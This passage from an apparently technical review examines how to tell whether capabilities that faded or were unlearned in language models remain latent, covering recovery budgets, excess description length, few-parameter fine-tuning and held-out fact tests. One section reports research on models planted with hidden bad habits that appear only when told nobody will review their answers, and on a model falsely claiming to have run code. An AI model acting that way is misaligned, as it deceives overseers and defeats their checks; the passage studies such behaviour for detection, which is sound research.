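*UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, already uses part of this procedure. It trains the unlearned model and a model retrained without the deleted images on the same 20 examples for 50 updates, then compares how much each changes. It does not use the retrained model to set the number of examples.

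#### An example with invented numbers

The scores below are invented. Suppose scores vary across repeated runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the researchers decide in advance to treat any average rise of more than four points as real. The table shows the faded model's results alongside two possible sets of results for the never-exposed model.

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
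|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed model, slow learner | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 19% | 38% |
| Never-exposed model, fast learner | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 41% | 58% | 66% |
| Faded model | 10% | 12% | 13% | 24% | 60% | 68% | 72% |

If the never-exposed model is the slow learner, it gains only two points after eight examples but nine after 16, so the budget is eight examples. The faded model gains 50 points within that budget, which is strong evidence that much of what returned was latent.

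If the never-exposed model is the fast learner, its score has also risen after eight examples, so the budget drops to four. The faded model's jump to 60% now falls outside the budget, and the never-exposed model gains 31 points from the same eight examples, compared with the faded model's 50. The remaining evidence is the score after four examples, when the faded model has gained 14 points and the never-exposed model three. That still suggests that something survived, but it is a much weaker result. If the faded model had scored 13% after four examples, the budget test would have provided no evidence of latency.

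A rule of "under ten examples" would have treated the two cases as identical.

Results beyond the budget still have some value. After eight examples the faded model leads the fast learner by 19 points, which may reflect savings. But both models are learning by then, so that interpretation depends much more on how well they match in general learning ability. The match matters within the budget too, since a faded model that is a better learner in general might begin to improve sooner.

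#### How the budget can mislead

Under this rule, noisier results give a larger budget, when they should give a smaller one. If the standard deviation in the example were ten points instead of two, the rule would allow a rise of 20 points, which the slow learner would not exceed until it had 32 examples. A careless experiment would make it easier to claim latency. A better rule sets the largest acceptable rise in advance, at perhaps five points, and requires enough runs to show with reasonable confidence that the never-exposed model's true rise is smaller. Three runs may be too few. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping*, the area under the recovery curve for one unlearning method ranged from 0.310 to 0.352 across three training seeds.

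A procedure that teaches nothing also passes the test. Under plain gradient descent in *Distance Is Not Enough*, the never-exposed model would not have improved however long it was trained, so the budget would have been enormous. No faded model would have recovered either, so the result would be useless rather than false. Settings that are only slightly too weak are more dangerous, because a small head start may let the faded model improve when the never-exposed model cannot. Researchers should therefore try several reasonable settings on the never-exposed model and keep the one that teaches it fastest, even though that gives the smallest budget. They can try the same settings on a password-locked model to check that they bring out a hidden capability.

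The never-exposed model may also be learning while its score stays flat. If a test counts only right and wrong answers, the model could be giving the right answers steadily more probability without yet ranking any of them first. The faded model might reach that point sooner just because it started closer to it. Where the right answers are known, their log-odds would show this, and the researchers could use those instead of the score to decide how many examples recovery may use.

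If one demonstration is enough to teach the never-exposed model, as with the fixed opponent at noughts and crosses, the budget for recovery examples is zero. The researchers then have to compare whole recovery curves or design a test whose answers could not have come from the recovery data.

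## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

A limit of 50 examples treats 50 one-letter answers the same as 50 long worked solutions. Measuring the recovery data in bits better reflects how much the training could have taught the model. Teaching an absent capability should take many bits, but uncovering a stored one should take few, because the training only has to indicate which existing ability to use. Donoway and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called *excess description length* (EDL), which estimates in bits the generalisable information that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.

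### Counting the cost of each label

If a model gives the correct label a probability $p$, an ideal code based on its predictions uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit that label. A label with probability one quarter takes 2 bits, and a label with probability 1 takes none. This is the usual training loss, expressed in bits. A label can be a single letter or a whole solution, whose length in bits is the sum over its tokens.

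Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions in a training set, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the model's current predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that example in the same way, so the copies stay identical. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, and they continue like this to the end of the set. Bob then has Alice's final model, although she never sent him any weights.

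The messages cost as many bits as the losses during this first pass add up to. But part of that cost taught the model nothing, because even the final model would need some bits to encode new labels of the same kind. EDL subtracts that part:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on label $i$ just before it trains on that label, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss per label on new examples.

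Suppose a model has a latent capability, and its losses on four successive training labels are 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, with a final test loss of 0.1 bits per label. Encoding those labels during training takes 2.4 bits in total, and encoding four new ones with the final model would take 0.4 bits, so the EDL is 2.0 bits. A second model lacks the capability, and its loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.1 bits over 100 examples. Encoding its training labels takes about 105 bits, and encoding 100 new ones with the final model would take 10 bits, so the EDL is about 95 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second absorbed almost 50 times as much information.

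Stopping training early can give a model that lacks the capability a lower EDL than one in which it is latent. For example, a third model that also lacks the capability might improve by 0.1 bits per example. If its first four labels take 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 bits to encode and its test loss is then 1.6 bits, its EDL is 7.4 − 4 × 1.6 = 1.0 bit. That is half the latent model's EDL, but only because the third model has learned so little. If training continued until its loss reached 0.1 bits, its EDL would be about 19 bits. A fair comparison therefore requires equal final performance.

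Further passes through the same data don't increase the number of bits needed to send the labels, since Bob already has them. They can raise EDL only by lowering the final test loss. The password-locked models that trained on one demonstration up to 1,024 times therefore received only one label, and their EDL cannot exceed the number of bits needed to send it. But EDL does not include the computing power those passes used.

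Measuring information in bits also makes it easier to compare different kinds of example. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about those models, the speaker points out that a multiple-choice question supplies basically one token of information. If there are four options and the model has no idea of the answer, that token supplies 2 bits, so 300 questions supply about 600 bits. A single 400-token solution would also supply 600 bits if each token supplied 1.5 bits. The amount of information in one demonstration may therefore be closer to that in a few hundred questions than it first appears.

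### Simplified cases of learning

Donoway and colleagues show how EDL behaves in several toy models, including one where the labels are random. If there are four equally likely options, each label takes 2 bits to encode, and each new label still takes 2 bits with the final model, so the expected EDL is zero. The model may have memorised the whole training set, but that doesn't help it answer new questions. Researchers can use this as a check by shuffling the labels in their recovery data, which should bring EDL close to zero.

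Arbitrary facts behave like random labels if the test covers different facts from the training. If a model had never learned a set of birthdays, training it on half of them and testing it on the other half would give an EDL of about zero. A low EDL therefore suggests a latent capability only if performance also improved a great deal.

Another toy model shows how a single example can unlock a broad ability. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a question. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of one eighth, so if "yes" is correct, the label provides 3 bits. Those 3 bits identify the rule, and the learner can answer every later question. In the same way, a pretrained model that could do any of 1,000 things with a prompt needs only about 10 bits to identify the right one, if it assigns them equal probability.

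Mutual information, the average amount one variable reveals about another, never exceeds the entropy of either variable (the average number of bits needed to encode it). Donoway and colleagues are therefore wrong to add that a low-entropy label can share much more information with the rule than the label's entropy. In this example, "no" is the correct answer seven times out of eight. A "no" takes only 0.19 bits to encode and eliminates one rule. Averaged over both answers, a label provides about 0.54 bits.

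If a rule saves 2 bits per input on 1% of inputs, learning it lowers the average test loss by only 0.02 bits. A faded capability that matters for 1% of a broad test could therefore return completely and barely affect EDL, so both the recovery data and the test should consist of inputs that need the capability.

EDL can badly understate what a model has learned when a task consists of many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are 100 pieces, each saving 2 bits on the questions that need it, and a model learns a piece by seeing it once. Donoway and colleagues' formula gives an EDL of about 1 bit after ten examples, 53 bits after 100 and almost 200 after 1,000. After ten examples the model has learned nearly ten pieces, worth about 19 bits, but EDL counts very little of that knowledge because the model still fails on most new questions.

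In this case, EDL per example rises to a peak at about 180 examples. Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern when a model learns something new, because what it learns early becomes more useful as it learns the rest. When training brings out a latent capability, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start, because the first few examples produce nearly all of the improvement.

Learning the answer format can disguise the pattern. The table continues the first two invented cases, assuming that the test loss after any number of examples equals the number of bits needed to encode the next label. In the last row, the first label takes 5 extra bits because the format is unfamiliar, and the model learns the format immediately.

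| Bits of EDL per example, by number of examples | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Absent capability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Absent capability, new format | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The third model's EDL per example falls steadily over the first 20 examples and rises only later, so anyone who stopped at 20 might wrongly conclude that the capability was latent. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Teaching the format beforehand would also help.

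### Giving a model the skill beforehand

*Bits That Count*, the 2026 companion paper, tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary, the models included Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

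This result alone could be circular, because nobody knows exactly what a pretrained model has stored, and a researcher might call a capability latent because it took few bits to bring out. The more important experiments therefore controlled what the model already knew. Before measuring EDL on a task, the researchers taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. This changed the task's pattern from the one expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to near zero.

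Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning their small transformers worked well even at a low learning rate if pretraining had included a strongly relevant capability.

Comparing a model that has the skill with one that lacks it follows the same logic as comparing a faded model with a never-exposed one. The comparison shows that prior learning can greatly reduce EDL, but not how much of that reduction would remain after long training on other material. Repeating the experiment with that additional training would make it much more relevant to ordinary fading. The comparison model should get an equal amount of unrelated training.

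A second possible test from the same experiments uses the number of parameters that fine-tuning may change. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trained parameter passes a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for latent capabilities and more than 1 bit for new ones. With a million trained parameters, the threshold would be roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits for a latent capability and over a million bits for a new one.

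This threshold is hard to interpret as a storage limit, because the same number of parameters evidently holds more when the model learns something new. Bringing out a latent capability may require a certain number of adjustable parameters, even if the data supply few bits. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question, so the thresholds are not yet a good way to classify a faded capability.

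### Training only a few parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, published in 2025, limits the number of trained parameters directly. It chooses parameters at random, trains only those, and measures how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one they recover:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{P_k - P_{\text{pretrained}}}{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{pretrained}}}$$

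Here $P_k$ is the score after training $k$ parameters. If a model scores 20% before fine-tuning and 60% after full fine-tuning, a $P_k$ of 40% recovers half the gap.

Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across different tasks, model sizes and model families, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as more parameters were trained. The paper presents this as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. That caution is appropriate, because the capabilities tested were probably latent, and the results don't show that so few parameters would be too few to teach a capability the model lacks.

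For arbitrary facts, though, limiting the number of trained parameters can come close to proving that the knowledge was latent. If each trained parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, however much data the training uses or repeats. If a model with 100 trained parameters then correctly answers questions about 1,000 invented facts, each with eight equally likely answers, it has produced 3,000 bits of information, and at least 1,400 of those bits must have come from the frozen weights. This would hold even if the recovery data had contained every answer. The example is an illustration rather than an established test, and it requires choosing which parameters to train without reference to the facts.

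The argument is much weaker for skills. A rule for multiplying numbers of any length has a short description, so a small update might be able to supply it.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method whose updates take up less than a kilobyte and often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. It achieved this only with large models trained by reinforcement learning, and did worse with smaller models or other training methods. Someone who tried it with ordinary demonstrations might therefore wrongly conclude that a capability was absent.

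Training a few parameters doesn't always mean changing only a few weights, either. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, TinyLoRA changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\right) V^{\top}$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the frozen weights, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and the $v_i$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), all the adapted matrices share one set of these numbers, so adjusting a single number alters weights throughout the model. By comparison, the smallest standard LoRA add-on for the same 7-billion-parameter model has about 2.5 million trained parameters.

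#### Finding the right fraction

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, added the comparison models this kind of test needs. They built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a hidden bad behaviour, such as leaving out obvious risks, which it showed only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other model never had the behaviour. The researchers could not tell the two apart using ten kinds of prompting attack.

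Kane and colleagues then trained a random fraction of each model's trainable parameters for 100 steps, using 450 blatant examples of the habit without the special system prompt. With 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden habit showed more of it than its partner in all five pairs. Neither model learned the habit when too few parameters were trained, and both did when too many were, so the gap was widest in between, at 3% to 10% for most habits and 10% to 50% for laziness (doing only part of a task).

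The test can therefore miss a real difference if the fraction is wrong. Like an example budget, the fraction needs to be fixed in advance, ideally using pairs of models whose histories are known. Even then, it may not suit another task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained nearly identical image classifiers on two datasets, and the dataset with 100 categories required more adjustable dimensions than the dataset with ten. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) similarly found that larger datasets required more trained parameters.

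Kane and colleagues also tested habits that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it abuse users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters brought the false claims to 64% of the level produced by training all of them. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. The difference may partly reflect safety training, which probably discourages abuse and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code.

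Another of their results shows why the method needs care when applied to capabilities. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so readily with 5% of its parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek to a similar degree. The model can presumably write Greek if asked, so it lacked the tendency rather than the ability. A model that needs more parameters to learn a behaviour may therefore still have the capability behind it. All of these experiments concern hidden habits, and none tests a capability that faded during training.

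### When a few bits build something new

Some researchers treat a small amount of training as nearly sufficient evidence that a capability was latent. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. It calls the idea that the capability was already in the pretrained weights "the most natural explanation". That may be correct, but 1,000 long solutions can carry a lot of information. If each had 5,000 tokens and taught the model a tenth of a bit per token, the total would be 500,000 bits, or about 60 kilobytes.

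Even a few bits can produce an ability the model never had. Suppose a model can perform ten basic operations and a new task requires three of them in a certain order. There are 1,000 possible sequences if operations can repeat, so about 10 bits specify the right one. Selecting one complete skill from 1,000 stored ones also takes about 10 bits. EDL cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how much information the training data had to add, not how the weights store the rest.

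Pretraining can also help with tasks it never covered. *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets* (2023) took T5-Small, a model pretrained on language, and trained only about 2 million of its 60 million parameters on tasks from other domains. The model still did better than a transformer trained from scratch. But 2 million parameters can hold a lot of new information, so this is weak evidence about very small updates.

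There is also no natural number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for a way to define how much a model already contains about a task. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model's weights:

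$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the chosen score and $\theta$ the model's weights. The program $P$ may contain training data, weight updates or a prompt, so these ways of adapting a model can be compared. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length below which adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the trade-off between length and score.

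They also compared models at different stages of training. Pretrained models could reach strong performance, but often only with programs megabytes or gigabytes long. After further training by the developers, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance. For a faded capability, the corresponding questions are how much later training has lengthened the program again, and whether it is still shorter than the one needed by a model never exposed to the capability.

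Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, because there may always be a shorter one that nobody has found. A short program for the faded model is solid evidence that little information is enough, but a long one for the never-exposed model might only mean that the researchers did not search hard enough, which would exaggerate the faded model's advantage.

EDL has a similar weakness because it depends on the training algorithm. If the latent model from the first example trained at a lower learning rate, its five labels might take 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits to encode. With the same final loss of 0.1, its EDL would be 3.7 bits instead of 2.0, although the model had stored the same amount of information. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), which compared ways of adapting language models to other kinds of data, changing the learning rate changed which method performed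 best.

Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise using the same algorithm in comparisons. As with relearning speed, though, it is fairer to search the same range of learning rates for both models and compare the lowest EDL each needs to reach the same final loss.

Strong suppression can give a latent capability a higher EDL than an absent one. If later training has left the faded model giving the right answer a probability of one in 1,000, encoding its first label takes about 10 bits. For a never-exposed model that gives four options equal probability, it takes 2 bits. If both models then needed no further examples and reached a test loss of zero, the faded model would have the higher EDL, even though it had kept the capability and only had to stop giving another answer. Publishing the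 code length of each label as well as the total would make such cases easier to spot.

These problems make a single EDL figure hard to interpret, but the difference between two well-matched models can still be informative. Suppose a faded model needs 40 bits to recover a skill. If never-exposed models need about 45 bits to learn it, the faded model's low figure is almost no evidence of latency. If never-exposed models need 4,000, the faded model must have kept something that replaced most of that information, unless it has become a much better learner in general. EDL varies with the examples and their order, so each figure should be averaged over several runs and reported with a confidence interval.

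## Testing on material that the recovery procedure did not supply

Recovery training may teach the capability being tested, so counting examples or bits helps only with a good comparison model. Researchers can instead test only what the recovery data could not have taught. If a capability consists of separate facts, they can retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. If it then gets more of the rest right than guessing would explain, some of those facts must have been in the weights already.

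Deeb and Roger use this idea to test unlearning. They randomly split the unlearned facts into a training set T and a validation set V, retrain the model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. The unlearning targeted both sets, so retraining on T should also undo whatever stops the model from answering questions about V. However, T must not leak information that helps a model work out the answers to V.

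The amount of retraining matters much less when the retraining data does not reveal the test answers. Deeb and Roger train for six passes over 628 facts, far more than a small limit on the number of examples would allow.

Zheng and colleagues used a similar split in their birthday experiment, where ordinary training had caused the forgetting, so the design can be used even when nobody has tried to remove the facts.

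### When a fact is gone from the weights

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and all the training text had said so. If training and then unlearning would still have produced the same weights, apart from random variation, the weights contain no information about the date. In symbols, unlearning has removed the answer if

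$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $I$ the mutual information between the two. For a faded capability, $U$ would stand for the later training during which it faded.

The definition covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess. It excludes, for example, the fact that the organisation is not a million years old, because a model can get this right without having stored the founding date.

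Nobody can measure this quantity directly, since that would mean training many models on different versions of history. Accuracy on V gives a minimum, though. If each question has $k$ equally likely answers and the model gets a share $a$ of them right, a standard result called Fano's inequality implies that the weights hold on average at least

$$\log_2 k - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2(k-1)$$

bits per answer, provided that T supplies none of them. Here $H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. With four options, a complete answer is worth 2 bits. Accuracy of 88% implies at least 1.3 bits per answer, 35% implies about 0.04, and 25% implies none.

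High accuracy on V therefore proves that the weights hold information, but low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may still have the facts in a form that retraining on T did not recover.

### What retraining brought back

Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3:

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
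|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General knowledge, split by subject area | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Dangerous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with invented names | Fine-tuning |

Each V contained 157 questions, and they repeated the retraining with two choices of V. They applied unlearning to the facts written as ordinary statements, but retrained and tested the model with four-option questions. One of the three unlearning methods made the statements less likely while preserving performance on other text. Another, RMU, disrupted the model's internal processing of the unwanted material, and the third trained the model on wrong answers.

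Their measure is the *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the question format doesn't favour the unlearned model. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

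A recovery rate of zero would be a misleading idea of failure, however. A model that has lost every fact still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Its recovery rate is therefore 25% divided by the original model's accuracy, which can be high if the questions are hard. Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects for this:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - c}{A_{\text{original}} - c}$$

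where $A$ is accuracy after retraining and $c$ is chance. The accuracies in the first column here are hypothetical.

| Original model's accuracy | Recovery rate from guessing alone | Corrected value of an 88% recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 84% |
| 70% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% |

The 88% recovery rate remains fairly high after the correction. A 50% rate would be much harder to interpret, because it could mean that a third of the knowledge came back (if the original model scored 100%) or none of it (if the original model scored 50%).

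#### The birthdays

The result for birthdays was very different. After the first unlearning method and the one that used wrong answers, retraining left accuracy on V below 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its highest accuracy was 31.2%. Compared with that baseline instead of 25%, the unlearned models had recovered almost nothing.

The 31.2% is probably not a sign that T taught the model about V. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested after each of six passes, and reported the best result on V. With 157 questions in each of two runs, guessing would give a best result of about 31% on average if the tests were independent. They aren't fully independent, so luck would contribute somewhat less, but it could easily account for most of the excess over 25%. The same selection also raises the unlearned model's score, so a floor measured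 in the same way is better than the theoretical 25%.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the birthdays. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates had such a large effect, since a second birthday for the same name shouldn't help a model find the first. Still, the change shows that a test of this kind can be very sensitive to small flaws in the dataset.

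Roger discusses the correction in a post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. The post suggests that invented facts taught by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so experiments on invented facts could make unlearning look better than it is. It also notes that this rests on a single dataset, although the result held over several runs.

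If the same is true of ordinary fading, experiments with recently planted facts would underestimate how much of an older capability survives. Zhou's model, for example, had learned its facts in at most 750 steps.

### Checking that the test can find hidden facts

Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining on T would reveal knowledge that was certainly still there. They taught a model the birthdays while updating only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn the birthdays while updating only the second half. The unlearning did not change the layers that had learned the birthdays, so it could only have hidden that knowledge.

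Accuracy on the birthdays fell to about a third, and retraining on T brought it back above 80%. The unlearning needed many attempts and a long search for suitable settings, but the recovery didn't need repeated attempts. The recovery makes the low scores on the ordinary birthday models more convincing, because it suggests that the same test can recover birthdays when they are present. Deeb and Roger say they don't know how well the result carries over to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

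They also tested RepNoise, a method that tries to make a model resistant to harmful fine-tuning by adding noise to its internal representations. After an unusually wide search over learning rates and numbers of passes, retraining on T matched the accuracy of fine-tuning the original model. With a narrower search, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such resistance by accident, but a faded model may still need a learning rate that a narrow search would miss.

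Retraining on T can fail to restore V if each fact is hidden in its own way. For example, Deeb and Roger describe a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering one does not uncover the others. Ordinary fading may do something similar. Palit and colleagues describe forgetting as a movement common to all the old facts combined with a separate drift for each one. Retraining on T could reverse the common movement and so restore V, but it cannot reverse drift that is specific to the facts in V.

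A good score on V is therefore strong evidence that the facts were latent, but a poor score could mean either that they were erased or that they were only hidden separately.

### How supposedly unrelated questions can help

Facts that look independent can be related. For their version of WMDP, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of 3,260 questions. They filtered out near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep. The filter was so strict that most of the questions it excluded could probably have been kept safely. They split MMLU by subject because questions within a subject may overlap.

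Such precautions may not be enough. Feng and colleagues found that the never-exposed Phi-1.5 improved on held-out questions about invented authors, which they had expected to be impossible because the questions concerned different people. Their set has ten questions for each of 200 authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, some authors would have appeared in both parts. But accidental patterns could also have helped the model with authors it had never encountered.

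The invented authors come from TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, and some of their names hint at their birthplaces. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, was born in Kuwait City. A model that learns from T to match birthplaces to names will do better on V even if it has stored nothing about the authors in V. A model could also do better on V by learning from any of the questions to choose the longest answer, a shortcut that O'Brien and colleagues found in their biology test.

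The only sure way to measure this leakage is to give a never-exposed model the same training on T. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays but not for the other three datasets, which had the high recovery rates. The models had learned that material in pretraining, so no never-exposed model was readily available. Shortcuts might explain some of the recovery on those three datasets but are unlikely to explain all of it, particularly for the dates, where the four options are years that differ only slightly.

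A model can also infer an answer from other facts it has kept. Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975, within days of Franco's death. A model that had lost one of these dates but remembered the other could work out the missing one. That would not be leakage, because T supplied neither date, but it wouldn't show that the model had stored the missing date either.

#### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

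The measured recovery also depends on how the model's answers are scored. Feng and colleagues scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways, taking either the letter from A to D with the highest probability or the option whose text had the highest probability, averaged over its tokens. Fine-tuning tended to restore unlearned models to their original accuracy when letters were scored, but they did not recover in the same way when the text was scored, particularly after an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation.

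Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found a similar gap for a model unlearned with RMU. They retrained it on related text that did not contain the answers, and compared multiple-choice accuracy with a score from 1 to 10 for written answers:

| | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52% | 5.9 |
| After unlearning | 31% | 1.9 |
| After retraining | 48% | 2.2 |

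Most of the written answers after retraining repeated the same token. When Hu and colleagues first cleared the layer that unlearning had disrupted, retraining raised the written score to 4.8, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40%. The model had evidently retained more than its first written answers showed, and the disrupted layer had prevented it from expressing the rest in writing.

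A multiple-choice test can also overstate recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, reports that only 40–47% of the recovered answers on such a test appeared genuine on inspection. In the others, the model contradicted itself or produced degenerate text.

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage across several answer formats. For a faded capability, the most useful format is the one in which the model originally showed the capability. Success in another format may still be evidence of latency, but researchers need to measure chance performance and leakage separately for each format.

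An advantage of written answers is that they can hardly ever be guessed. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues also used Phi-1.5 and TOFU, but asked the model for the titles of books by the invented authors. A never-exposed copy still scored 0% after training on the recovery data, whereas Feng and colleagues' never-exposed copy improved on multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark. The amounts of training differed, but it is much easier to improve at choosing among four options than to come up with the right title.

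### Whether a prompt can carry the answers

Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against putting a dictionary in the prompt is easy to apply when people write the prompt. But a prompt produced by an automated search can look like nonsense, and then reading it won't show whether it contains the answers.

Feng and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues. A search using fewer than ten questions had produced a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a biology test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues compare the space in the prompt with the space the correct answers would take up. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the figures are

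$$\text{prompt: } 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{answers: } 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The prompt may therefore be just large enough to contain the answers, and they argue that nobody can tell whether it restored the model's knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

Their second figure is too high, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. By Fano's inequality, 55% accuracy on four-option questions requires about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in all. An ideal code for the answers would leave most of the prompt empty, so the argument about space is stronger than they claim.

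But a prompt with room for the answers need not contain them. The answers to ten questions amount to at most 20 bits, and the search had no access to the other 1,290 questions. Specific answers to those could have come only from a model that contained the knowledge. If they came from the unlearned model, the knowledge had not been removed. They could also have come from the original model, which guided the search, but the search used that model only on the few questions it was given. It seems unlikely that this guidance could have supplied hundreds of unrelated answers.

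A general shortcut, such as choosing the longest option, is a more plausible source of false recovery. It takes very little information to specify, so a search might find it from a handful of questions, and it would raise the score on all the others.

In a follow-up test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it had memorised much of it, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a prompt. When they gave the prompt to the original model, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that prompts can inject knowledge.

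The experiment shows that such a prompt can raise a score considerably, but not why. The ordinary model may have known more biology than its 39.9% score reflected, and the prompt may have helped it use that knowledge or given it a shortcut. Repeating the search with a copy trained on shuffled answers would help separate these explanations. If the prompt found with that copy worked just as well, that prompt could not have been supplying the correct answers.

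Feng and colleagues gave the unlearned model the kind of prompt that Łucki and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the answer letters but 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote, which suggests that much of the prompt's effect was specific to multiple choice. For a faded capability, it is safest to test written answers as well and to give the same prompt to a never-exposed model. Searching for prompts without using the pre-fade checkpoint would also remove one possible source of leaked answers.

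### Recovery from related text

Retraining can also use material other than facts from the same list. Hu and colleagues tried to "jog" an unlearned model's memory with material that was related to the test but did not contain the answers. In the TOFU experiment, they retrained the model on text that omitted one book title for each of ten authors. When the unlearning had been light, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Recovery became harder with more unlearning. It also declined after about 40 steps of retraining, so longer retraining isn't always better.

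They did something similar with the Harry Potter novels, withholding every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The retrained model again produced the name. The pretrained model probably knew such a famous character before the experiment began, so the result shows that the unlearning failed to remove the name, but not which stage of training stored it.

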